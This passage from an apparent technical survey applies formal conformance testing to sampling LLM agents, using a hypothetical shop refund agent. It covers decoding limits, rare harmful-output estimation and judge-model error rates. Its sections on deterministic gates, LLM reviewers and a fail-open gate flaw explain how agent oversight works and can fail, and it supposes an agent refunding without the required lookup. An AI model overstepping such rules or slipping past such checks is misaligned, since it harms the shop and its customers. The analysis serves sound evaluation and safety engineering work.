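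The complete testing assumption says that k runs of a test case reveal every response the implementation can give. If all k runs pass, then no failing run is possible, and the implementation passes the test case in Tretmans's sense. A laboratory that chooses k = 50 and sees fifty refunds may therefore conclude that the agent always gives a refund in that test. But an agent that issues a voucher once in a million runs would almost certainly produce the same fifty refunds, and the conclusion would be wrong. The laboratory cannot tell from the runs that its k was too small until a new response appears.

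Hierons uses the assumption to avoid unnecessary tests. He studies adaptive test cases, in which the tester's next input depends on the responses so far. He determines, under three different assumptions, when a tester can be sure from earlier observations that an adaptive test case would show nothing new.

Under the complete testing assumption, the tester treats as impossible any response that earlier tests have not revealed. To decide whether to run a planned test case, the tester follows its tree along only the branches for responses already seen. If earlier tests have already applied the next input at every point along these branches, the tester can skip the test case.

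A weaker assumption is that whenever a response is possible, its probability is at least p. A particular series of j responses then has a probability of at least p^j, and the probability of missing it in m independent runs is at most (1 − p^j)^m. To bring that probability down to δ, the tester needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − p^j).

If p is 0.1 and δ is 1%, the tester needs 44 runs for a single response, 459 for a series of two and 4,603 for a series of three. These figures apply to one particular series. If ten different series have yet to appear, the tester needs to set δ to 0.1% for each to keep the overall risk at 1%, which raises the number of runs for series of three to 6,905.

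Without an assumption about how the implementation chooses its responses, the tester can rule out new responses only after seeing every response the test case could record. If the test case can fail, these include forbidden responses, so passing runs alone can never rule out new responses.

In another paper, *Testing from a Non-Deterministic Finite State Machine Using Adaptive State Counting*, Hierons uses the responses seen during testing to decide which further tests are needed. This can make the test suite smaller, and the tester can stop generating tests after the first failure.

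### Finite test suites for ioco

A laboratory that could see every response to one test case would still have more test cases to run, because Tretmans's algorithm can generate infinitely many. Simao and Petrenko proved that a finite test suite can be complete for ioco if the tester rules out enough implementations in advance. The models the tester still considers possible form the fault domain.

Their fault domain contains only implementations that have no more input states (states in which the system accepts inputs) than the specification. Each implementation must also be input-eager, meaning that it handles any waiting input before producing output. This avoids conflicts between the tester's inputs and the implementation's outputs.

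The theorem also needs several assumptions about the models. A state that accepts one input must accept every input. The same event in the same state must always lead to the same next state, though a state may allow several outputs. The system must start in a quiescent state and can't produce outputs forever without an input. Any two input states must be distinguishable by testing. Every conforming implementation must have a counterpart for each of the specification's input states.

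The test suite brings the implementation to each input state, applies every input there, and then runs further tests to identify the resulting state. Suppose the specification has four input states and an implementation passes the suite. The identifying tests show that the implementation has at least four input states, and the fault domain allows no more than four. Each state therefore matches one in the specification, and there is no extra state where a fault could go undetected.

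The theorem limits the number of test cases but not the number of runs. Simao and Petrenko define passing a test case in terms of everything the implementation could do, much as Tretmans does. If the implementation's outputs vary between runs, the laboratory still needs the complete testing assumption, or something similar, to conclude from a finite number of runs that the implementation passes.

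The limit on states is just as important. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) proves for finite state machines that any finite test suite stops being complete once implementations may have enough states. *A conformance relation and complete test suites for I/O systems* (2019) constructs finite complete sets of tests for ioco with a chosen limit m, but someone still has to justify that choice. One extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states in an ordinary program. A language-model agent bases each reply on the conversation so far, so every different conversation may put it in a different state, and a small limit would not be credible.

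### Verdict functions

Hierons takes a different approach and asks what a tester may conclude from the observations already made, whether or not the test suite was complete. He proposes verdict functions, which give one verdict to a whole set of observations, O. The tester also chooses a fault domain, Φ, and assumes that the implementation behaves exactly like one of the models in it. Each observation eliminates the models that could not have produced it, and the ideal verdict depends on which models are left:

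| Models in Φ that could have produced all of O | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At least one, and all of them conform | correct |
| At least one, and none of them conforms | incorrect |
| Some that conform and some that do not | uncertain |
| None | inconsistent |

"Correct" is a much stronger verdict than "pass" because it covers everything the implementation could do. "Uncertain" differs from "inconclusive" because the verdict can be uncertain even when every run in O exercised its test purpose.

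Hierons orders the verdicts by how much they eliminate. Uncertain is at the bottom and inconsistent at the top. Correct and incorrect are in between, and neither ranks above the other. He then defines four properties of a verdict function:

- It is valid if it returns incorrect or inconsistent whenever O contains something the specification forbids.
- It is sound if it never eliminates a possibility that Φ and O leave open. While a conforming model remains, it may return only correct or uncertain. While a non-conforming model remains, it may return only incorrect or uncertain. If both kinds remain, it must therefore return uncertain.
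- It is monotonic if adding observations never moves the verdict down the order or across from correct to incorrect, or the reverse.
- It is precise if it always returns the verdict in the table.

Every precise verdict function is also valid, sound and monotonic.

The verdict depends on what the tester assumes at the start. For a tester who assumes nothing about the implementation, the basic verdict function is suitable. It returns "incorrect" if the tester has seen a failure and "uncertain" otherwise. The maximal valid function suits a tester who assumed from the start that the implementation conforms, and it returns "inconsistent" if the tester has seen a failure and "correct" otherwise. A laboratory that declares a product conforming after any set of passes, without further argument, is in effect using the maximal valid function.

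For deterministic finite state machines with at most m states, a tester can compute the precise verdict by finding the smallest conforming machine and the smallest non-conforming machine that could have produced O. The verdict is "incorrect" if only the conforming machine needs more than m states, and "correct" if only the non-conforming one does. It is "uncertain" if neither does and "inconsistent" if both do. Hierons proves that finding the smallest conforming machine is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. A tester can estimate the sizes instead, but the estimates must never be too high, because an overestimate could rule out a machine that is still possible.

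### A fault that neither run shows alone

In one of Hierons's examples, the specification has four states, inputs a and b, and outputs 0 and 1. The tester assumes that the implementation is deterministic and has at most four states. In one run, the tester sends b, b, b and receives 1, 1, 1. In another, the tester sends a, b, b and receives 0, 1, 0. The specification permits both runs, and either one alone gives the verdict "uncertain".

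Together, the two runs give the verdict "incorrect". The first two steps of each run lead to the same state of the specification. The third input is b in both runs, but the implementation outputs 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Because the implementation is deterministic, it must have been in two different states. If it conformed, both would correspond to the same state of the specification, and it would need at least one more state for each of the specification's other three. That makes at least five states, but the tester has assumed that the implementation has at most four.

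The verdict depends on that limit. If the limit is low, even a single run that the specification permits can lead to a verdict of incorrect. For example, the same specification permits the inputs b, b, b to produce 1, 0, 1, but the verdict on that run is incorrect with a limit of four states and uncertain with a limit of five. A verdict of incorrect without an observed failure is therefore only as reliable as the assumed fault domain. An observed failure disproves conformance whatever the tester assumed about the number of states.

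### When the assumptions are wrong

An inconsistent verdict is evidence that the tester's assumptions are false, because no model in the fault domain could have produced the observations. Hierons gives the example of a program that stores numbers. The specification allows it to retrieve any one of them, but the tester assumes that it is deterministic and always retrieves the number added most recently.

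The tester adds 2, then 1, and the program retrieves 2. The specification permits this, but a conforming program that fitted the assumption would have retrieved 1, so the verdict is "incorrect". When the tester repeats the test, the program retrieves 1, and the verdict changes to "inconsistent" because no deterministic program could give both results. The assumption was wrong, so the "incorrect" verdict is no longer justified and the program may conform.

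### Verdict functions for a system that varies

Hierons mainly considers deterministic implementations, even where the specification allows several answers. The shop's agent would violate that assumption if it gave a refund in one run of a test and a replacement in the next. The precise verdict would then be inconsistent, and would remain so even if a later run ended in a voucher. Because a voucher is a forbidden output, it would still disprove conformance, so the laboratory should record forbidden outputs separately from the verdict.

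The definitions themselves also work for a fault domain that contains systems whose outputs vary between runs. Any forbidden output eliminates all the conforming models, as before. Several permitted outputs can also reveal a fault together if the requirement compares one run with another. Heerink and Tretmans mention a system that must either always produce x or always produce y. If one run produces x and another produces y, each run passes on its own, but together they show that the system does not conform. The shop would have such a requirement if it had to choose one remedy for damaged items and offer it to every customer.

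The verdict "correct" is much harder to obtain. If the fault domain includes an agent that usually gives a refund but occasionally a voucher, no number of refunds can eliminate it, and a sound verdict function must return "uncertain". The tester can reach "correct" only by assuming something that rules out such agents, such as that fifty runs would have revealed the voucher. In Hierons's definitions, O is a set and does not record how often each observation occurred, so fifty refunds in identical runs give the same O as one refund. To use the number of repetitions as evidence, whether through the complete testing assumption or a statistical rule, the definitions must be extended so that the verdict function also takes the counts.

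## Can a model that samples its outputs conform in the ioco sense?

A language model that samples from its full softmax distribution can produce any text, including text that its specification forbids. Under ioco, it therefore conforms only to a specification that forbids nothing, and a laboratory can work this out without running a test. Developers can avoid this by making the forbidden outputs impossible. Some decoding methods block them as the model chooses tokens, but a check in the code around the model is usually more dependable.

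### From softmax to non-conformance

The argument takes five steps.

1. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so any token can come next.
2. The probability of a whole text is a product of finitely many such numbers and is therefore also above zero. The model can write any text up to the length limit that the software sets.
3. Some of those texts are forbidden outputs. One string of tokens offers the customer a voucher, and another calls the payment tool before any lookup.
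4. Whenever the model has a turn, out(i after σ) therefore contains every output that a text can express. It also contains δ, because the model may end its text immediately and send nothing.
5. Ioco requires the specification to allow everything in that set. If it forbids even one output at one of the model's turns, the model does not conform.

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, similarly describes a language model as a probability measure on finite strings of tokens. Better instructions and further training can't change the conclusion, because they alter the scores but not the formula. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that prompting and fine-tuning only change token probabilities, and that removing an output from the support takes a different kind of method.

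Ioco therefore can't be used to compare such models, since they all fail, whether they give forbidden replies often or almost never. Suppose a forbidden reply is 100 tokens long and each token has a probability of one in 100,000. The reply has a probability of 10^−500, so no customer will ever receive it, but the model still fails ioco because the reply is possible.

A fail verdict from a test is still correct. It proves something the laboratory already knew, but it adds information about frequency. If a voucher appears within fifty runs, its probability is unlikely to be as low as one in a million, because an output that rare has only a 0.005% chance of appearing in that many runs.

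### Decoding methods that make outputs impossible

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so only one output is possible for each input. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, consider it imprecise to call a language model inherently random, because the same model can run with or without sampling. Apart from small numerical differences between runs, a greedy agent is an ordinary deterministic implementation, which may or may not conform.

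Rare failures can still occur under greedy decoding, but they depend on the input. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study how often a randomly drawn input makes a small greedy model rank a particular token first. The probabilities in their experiments range from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Similarly, a greedy version of the shop's agent might look up the order for nearly every customer but skip the lookup for one unusual phrasing.

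Top-k and top-p truncation keep the randomness but set the probability of the less likely tokens to exactly zero. Hydari and Iqbal give an example in which a customer-support agent has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The table shows their probabilities at three temperatures. The last row shows how many would remain under top-p truncation at 95%, which keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

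| Next action | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |
| Tokens kept at 95% | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Truncation makes it impossible for the agent to deny the request at a temperature of 1, but denial is possible again at a temperature of 2, although the model's scores are the same. Truncation removes tokens because they rank low, whether or not the specification forbids them. If the forbidden token ranks high, truncation makes it more likely, because the remaining tokens share the probability of those removed.

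Truncation also removes single tokens, while a specification usually forbids whole messages or actions. To prove that a forbidden message is impossible, the laboratory would have to show that every way of writing it includes a token that truncation removes. Even if only two tokens remained at each step, a reply of 50 tokens could take about 10^15 forms. So under truncation the laboratory no longer knows in advance that the model fails to conform, but it usually can't show that it conforms either.

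Other methods replace softmax. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) proposed formulas that can give unlikely tokens a probability of exactly zero. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) shows that one such formula, sparsemax, always keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, where k depends on the scores. Like top-k truncation, sparsemax therefore still allows a forbidden token if its score is high.

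Grammar-constrained decoding can exclude outputs that break a rule. The developer writes a formal grammar of valid outputs. At each step, the software masks every token that cannot lead to a valid output by setting its probability to zero before sampling. If the masks are exact, every completed output follows the grammar. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) presents GreatGramma, a program with a machine-checked proof that it computes the correct masks.

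The shop could give the agent a grammar that allows only a refund command or a replacement command in response to a request about a damaged item. The model could then sample freely between the two and never issue a voucher or stay silent. Longer outputs are harder to guarantee. *Decode-Time Grammars* notes that masking does not guarantee that the model will finish or that its output will be correct in meaning. A grammar can make every refund command well formed, but it can't ensure that a free-text apology mentions the payment error.

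Masking can also change how often the model gives each valid answer. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that sampling with masks generally produces a different distribution from sampling freely and keeping only the valid outputs. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. Every continuation is valid after B, but only one in a hundred is valid after A. Among the valid outputs from free sampling, 98.5% start with B. With masks, only 40% do, because both first tokens are allowed and the software then forces a valid continuation after A. This doesn't affect an absolute requirement about the format, but it could raise or lower the agent's success rate under R2.

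### Rounding

Strictly speaking, a running model can't produce every text, because computers round very small numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−110) rounds to zero, so at a temperature of 1 a token whose score is 110 below the highest one normally gets a probability of zero. The random number generator also limits the outputs. If the software starts each run from a 64-bit seed and everything else is fixed, a prompt can lead to at most 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, different outputs. By comparison, Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens.

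*Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) found that rounding made a model's texts visibly less varied. The sampling method adds random noise to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic limits how large the noise can be, so unlikely tokens came up too rarely. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic restored the variety. The study tested diffusion models, which do not write one token after another, but it notes that the standard sampler for models such as Llama uses the same method. *GRAFT* (2026) measured that sampler on an artificial distribution and found no visible shortage of unlikely tokens. Over 400,000 draws, they came up 0.993 times as often as they should have, with an uncertainty of 0.011. That is too few draws to show what happens to outputs with a probability of one in a billion.

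Rounding is a poor basis for a claim of conformance. Nobody chose which outputs it removes, so it may leave forbidden ones in place. A new chip or software library may also bring back outputs it had removed.

### A check outside the model

R1 forbids the agent from issuing a refund without looking up the order. A few lines of ordinary code can guarantee that the agent follows this rule. For each conversation, the code keeps a list of the orders whose records the database has returned. When the model writes a call to the payment tool, the code forwards the call only if the order is on the list. Otherwise, the model receives an error message and can then look up the order.

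The code never forwards a refund for an order that has not been looked up, whatever the model writes. The refund is therefore not in out(i after σ) for any trace σ without that lookup. The proof does not depend on the model's probabilities, so it holds for any number of conversations, any temperature and any model.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested checks of this kind, which they call gates, on simulated airline customer service. One of their four gates is nearly the same as R1, since it blocks changes to any record the agent has not read in the current session. The airline's tools carried out any well-formed call, even one the written policy forbade. Without gates, 78% of the failures of an agent based on GPT-4o mini left the database in a wrong state and produced no error message. The gates raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs,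 and the improvement was almost the same when they repeated the experiment with 750 runs per condition. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that experiment.

A gate guarantees only that the agent does not take the forbidden action. The agent may still fail to help the customer, and a badly chosen gate may block valid actions, which matters for R2. Reddy and colleagues found that one gate was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while another was right only 5% of the time.

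Their gates also let a call through if the gate crashes, so that a programming error doesn't block valid calls. This choice could undo the guarantee for R1. If a malformed order number crashes the check and the payment tool still accepts the call, the forbidden refund is possible again, because a sampling model has a nonzero probability of writing that number. The shop's check has to block the call whenever it cannot reach a decision, and the agent must have no other route to the payment tool.

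The check must also rely on records that the model can't invent. The gates in *NOMOS* (2026) use facts from tool results and the user's messages and ignore the model's own claims. The paper compares them with PolicyGuard, in which another language model reviews each action that changes data. In its tests, the reviewing model made the simulations take 74% longer on average, while a deterministic gate decided in microseconds. If the reviewer samples its decision from the full softmax distribution, it can approve any action, so it makes a forbidden refund less likely but not impossible.

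A deterministic check can still enforce the wrong rule, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns. If the shop's code checked only that some lookup had happened, the agent could look up one order and refund another. But the check is a small, deterministic program, so ordinary conformance testing suits it well. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a policy check between an agent and its tools, with conformance tests that compare the check's code with its formal model.

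With this solution, the system as a whole conforms, but the model alone does not. The model still sometimes writes refund calls without a lookup, so the guarantee no longer holds if the shop uses the model elsewhere without the check. The laboratory must therefore count !refund only when a call reaches the payment tool, and the implementation under test must include the code between the model and that tool. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends enforcing a policy this way wherever its definition is concrete enough, and using prompts only as guidance.

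R3 is harder to check because a simple program cannot reliably tell whether a free-text reply informs the customer about a payment error. The shop could avoid this problem by having the code send a fixed notice whenever the payment tool reports an error. R3 would then hold as long as the code worked and the model's reply did not contradict the notice.

### What counts as an output

The specification also needs an output alphabet, the list of outputs it treats as different. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish variation in tokens, in the model's whole output, in the agent's actions and in the business result. A laboratory could define its outputs at any of these levels, or sort complete replies into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

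If the specification defines outputs as tokens or exact messages, it will leave out some acceptable wordings, and the test will fail agents for harmless differences. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes the correctness of an agent as "distributional rather than point-valued", because the same request can lead to different, equally acceptable answers. The shop can instead define one output, !error_notice, that covers every message telling the customer about the payment error.

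The alphabet must still distinguish everything that the requirement distinguishes. An alphabet of only tool calls is enough for R1 but can't express R3, which concerns what the agent tells the customer. Within that limit, a coarser alphabet avoids more false failures over wording.

The full-support argument still applies with a coarse alphabet. If even one possible text counts as unacceptable, a sampling model can produce the output !unacceptable. Grouping texts also adds their probabilities, so unacceptable outputs may be fairly common even if each unacceptable text is extremely rare. A laboratory that estimates the probability of one particular bad sentence can therefore greatly underestimate how often the model gives any bad answer.

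### Where a single failure stops being decisive

An agent that resolves exactly 95% of eligible requests correctly meets R2, but it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of making at least one mistake in 20 independent runs. The single-failure rule breaks down when the laboratory issues a fail verdict for a wrong resolution. R2 permits some wrong resolutions, so a specification that includes R2 must allow them as outputs, and a single one is not an invalid event. Only the proportion of wrong resolutions can violate R2, and ioco cannot express a proportion over many runs.

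One violation of an absolute requirement is still enough for a fail verdict, but testing will probably miss a rare one. Suppose the shop has no check for R1 and the agent issues a refund without a lookup in one conversation in a million. A test of 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss it. Over ten million conversations, however, the shop should expect about ten such refunds, and the chance of none is about 0.005%.

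Over one million conversations, the shop's expected number of such refunds is one, but the probability of at least one is about 63%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) confuse the expected number with the probability in a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, where they give the probability as approximately 1.

A large service can produce even very rare outputs many times a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day.

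A developer who can't make a forbidden output impossible can replace the absolute requirement with a maximum rate, such as one violation in ten million conversations. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety depends on how often rare events might occur rather than on whether they can. To test against such a rate, the developer needs a way to measure very small probabilities.

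### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

The simplest method is to sample many times. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests and compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. A judge model scored the answers. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
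|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The results show that repeated sampling can readily produce outputs that a single answer would miss. However, the judge may have wrongly flagged some harmless answers as harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one.

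Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute and is still far too few to estimate probabilities of one in a million. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a certain answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in a million, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/100,000. The sum of the weights divided by the total number of samples estimates the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer. The estimate will be too low if the original model can give harmful answers that the altered model can't.

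With this method, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that the estimate for one request is a poor predictor of the estimate for another with the same meaning. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10^−12, and a paraphrase raised it to about one in 700. Their direct check used 10,000 samples, too few to confirm the smaller figure.

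Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events and checked them against independently estimated reference values. They also use importance sampling, but they train the altered model with a signal that requires no examples of the rare event. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates fell, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true value, using 128 samples per estimate after training.

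Liu and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event without building an altered model. Their program writes many replies at once, pausing at intervals to copy those that seem to be heading towards the event and drop some of the others. It then adjusts the weights of the remaining replies so that the final estimate is correct on average. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000, according to more than a million direct samples. With 14,336 samples, one of the best versions of the new method gave an average estimate of 1.29 in 100,000. But the spread over 40 repetitions was 2.00 in 100,000, larger than the estimate, so a laboratory that ran the method once could get a very misleading result.

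These three methods estimate the probability for a fixed prompt, whereas a deployed system receives many different ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the risk across many queries from a small test set. They estimate the probability of the unwanted behaviour for each of 100 to 1,000 test queries. They then fit a line to the ten highest estimates, on a transformed scale, and extend the line to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

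In tests with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, so they left out other wordings of the same instructions. The forecasts also depend on users sending the same kinds of queries as in the test set, which may not happen if attackers adapt.

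A developer who wants to fix a rare failure also needs typical examples of it. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared ways of finding such examples. They collected one billion answers from a small model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, and searched them automatically for seven simple behaviours, such as using a profane word or a Chinese character. From these they built 21 tasks, in which the behaviour's probability ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. No method they tested both used little compute and matched the model's real distribution of failures. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little compute, but the examples differed greatly from those that arose naturally. Training a copy of the model on natural examples worked better with a large compute budget, but the developer first had to sample the original model many times to find those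 examples.

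## Can a recorded failure be mistaken or impossible to repeat?

A fail verdict disproves conformance only if the judge classified the output correctly and the output came from the implementation under test. Neither is certain for an AI system. Running the test again may not settle the question, because a model that samples its outputs may never repeat the failure, and even a model at temperature zero can answer the same request differently on a busy server.

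### When most recorded failures are false

Suppose 1% of the shop agent's outputs are truly bad. The judge flags 90% of the bad outputs, but also 2% of the good ones. Over 10,000 runs, the expected results are:

| | Judge records a fail | Judge records a pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All outputs | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The laboratory would record a fail in 288 of 10,000 runs, but only 90 of those fails, or 31%, would be real. Although the judge is right in about 98% of runs, there are 99 good outputs for every bad one, so it fails more good outputs than bad ones.

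As the agent improves, a larger share of its recorded fails are mistaken. If only 0.1% of outputs were bad, the laboratory would still record a fail in about 2.1% of runs, and only 4% of those fails would be real. An agent that never broke a requirement would have an 87% chance of at least one recorded fail in 100 runs, so a laboratory that treated any fail as proof of non-conformance would probably reject it.

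A person could review the 288 flagged runs and remove the false failures, but would not find the ten bad outputs that the judge passed. Running the judge again on the flagged outputs and keeping only the failures that recur takes less human work. If the judge's errors were independent between runs, about 95% of the remaining failures would be real. If it made the same error on an output every time, the second check would not remove any false failures.

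*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of models that grade essays, supports the more pessimistic assumption. Nine of the twelve judges reached the study's threshold for reliability with a single score per essay, so repeated scoring could add little reliability. But on three of the four essay sets, even the best judge's error was at least as large as the disagreement between two trained human raters. The study concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

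### Correcting the failure rate

If the laboratory knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards to the true failure rate. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form:

true failure rate = (observed failure rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of bad outputs that the judge flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good outputs that it flags. The formula holds because the observed failures are the flagged bad outputs plus the flagged good ones. In the example, it gives (2.88 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 1%, the true rate.

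The formula works only if the judge flags bad outputs more often than good ones. The laboratory also has to measure both error rates on a calibration set, which consists of outputs that people have labelled as good or bad. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the share of bad outputs in this set need not match the share in the test. A laboratory can therefore collect extra bad outputs for calibration, which would bias several other correction methods.

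However, the judge's error rates must be the same in the calibration set and the test set. They may differ if, for example, the calibration set contains blatant violations and the test set contains subtle ones. In the earlier example, if the judge flagged 3% of good outputs during the test instead of the 2% measured in calibration, the formula would give a failure rate of 2.1%, more than double the true rate.

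*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used a judge model to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. In calibration, the model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs, so it had to assume that the rates also held outside the calibration set. That set contained no pairs from two human reviewers, and the study calls the transfer of the error rates to those pairs "plausible but untested".

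The corrected rate can also be very uncertain when failures are rare. Suppose the laboratory has 10,000 test runs and a calibration set of 100 bad outputs and 200 good ones. With the error rates above, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so an estimate of 1% is compatible with a true rate of zero or 3%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from estimating the false positive rate, because the 200 good outputs produce only about four false alarms. With 10,000 labelled good outputs, the standard error would fall to about 0.25 points.

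A laboratory that has to pay people to label outputs anyway might get a more precise estimate of the failure rate without the judge. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches using the same number of human labels, assuming that the judge can assess unlimited further outputs at no cost. If the true failure rate is 1% and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, their condition implies that it must classify about 99% of each correctly before it gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

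A judge can also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored transaction agents in production and caught only about a fifth of defect patterns. With a detection rate that low, a reported failure rate of 10% would imply a true rate between 29% and 56%, depending on how often the judge flags good outputs. The paper offers this range only as a rough illustration, because it measured detection by pattern rather than by conversation turn. It concludes more firmly that a reported rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate.

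The formula corrects a rate but can't identify which of the 288 failures are real. The corrected rate is enough for a rate requirement such as R2. For an absolute requirement, the laboratory has to confirm at least one failure individually, by checking the order of the tool calls for R1 or having a person read the agent's message for R3.

### How accurate and consistent are model judges?

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models from nine providers, including models released as late as April 2026, in about 541,000 judgments. The judges usually had to choose the better of two answers rather than give a pass or fail. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the judges agreed with the labels on 65% to 96% of items. Even the best judge was therefore wrong on about 4% of items, twice the false positive rate in the example above.

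On MT-Bench, which uses expert preferences, agreement was between 79% and 85%. Some agreement occurs by chance, so the study also reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. A laboratory that reports just the percentage of matching verdicts can make its judge look much better than it is.

Norman and colleagues also had 16 models repeat their judgments at temperature zero. The average reliability between repetitions, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 but also had the strongest tendency to favour answers by position, regardless of content, so consistency is weak evidence that a judge is right.

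AI judges vary more when they sample their outputs than when they run at temperature zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair. At temperature zero, the averages for the two judges were still 2.8% and 7.9%. Some of this disagreement may come from the order of the answers, which was randomized between trials. The answers were also close in quality, and clear violations should be easier to judge consistently.

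Yagubyan estimates that a majority vote needs 11 trials, on average, to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. Voting makes the verdict more repeatable, but it doesn't correct a mistake that recurs in most trials.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

Decoding at temperature zero is greedy, so the same input should produce the same output. In practice it often doesn't, because the tokens' scores can change slightly between runs.

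Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result after each calculation, so the order of additions can affect a sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a simple example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, the result is 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10^20 from itself first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. The article also reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

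The main calculations in a language model normally add their numbers in a fixed order, as long as the size of the job stays the same. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results were identical to the last bit. The lab argues that outputs don't usually vary because a graphics processor adds the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finish, although this is a common explanation.

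However, the size of the job depends on other users, because a server processes several requests together in a batch to save time, and the batch size changes with demand. The programs that do the calculations, called kernels, may divide a sum differently for a small batch than for a large one. This changes the order of the additions and can alter the last digits of the scores.

Such a small difference matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose the shop's agent gives a score of 12.5003 to a token that starts an order lookup and 12.5001 to one that starts a refund. A rounding difference of 0.0003 between them can reverse their order, so that the agent issues a refund without a lookup. The changed token then affects everything the agent writes afterwards.

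A server may be completely deterministic for someone who controls every request, because the same requests in the same batches give the same outputs. A laboratory using a public service controls only its own requests, not the others batched with them. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that benchmarks, model judges and regression tests commonly rely on outputs at temperature zero being repeatable.

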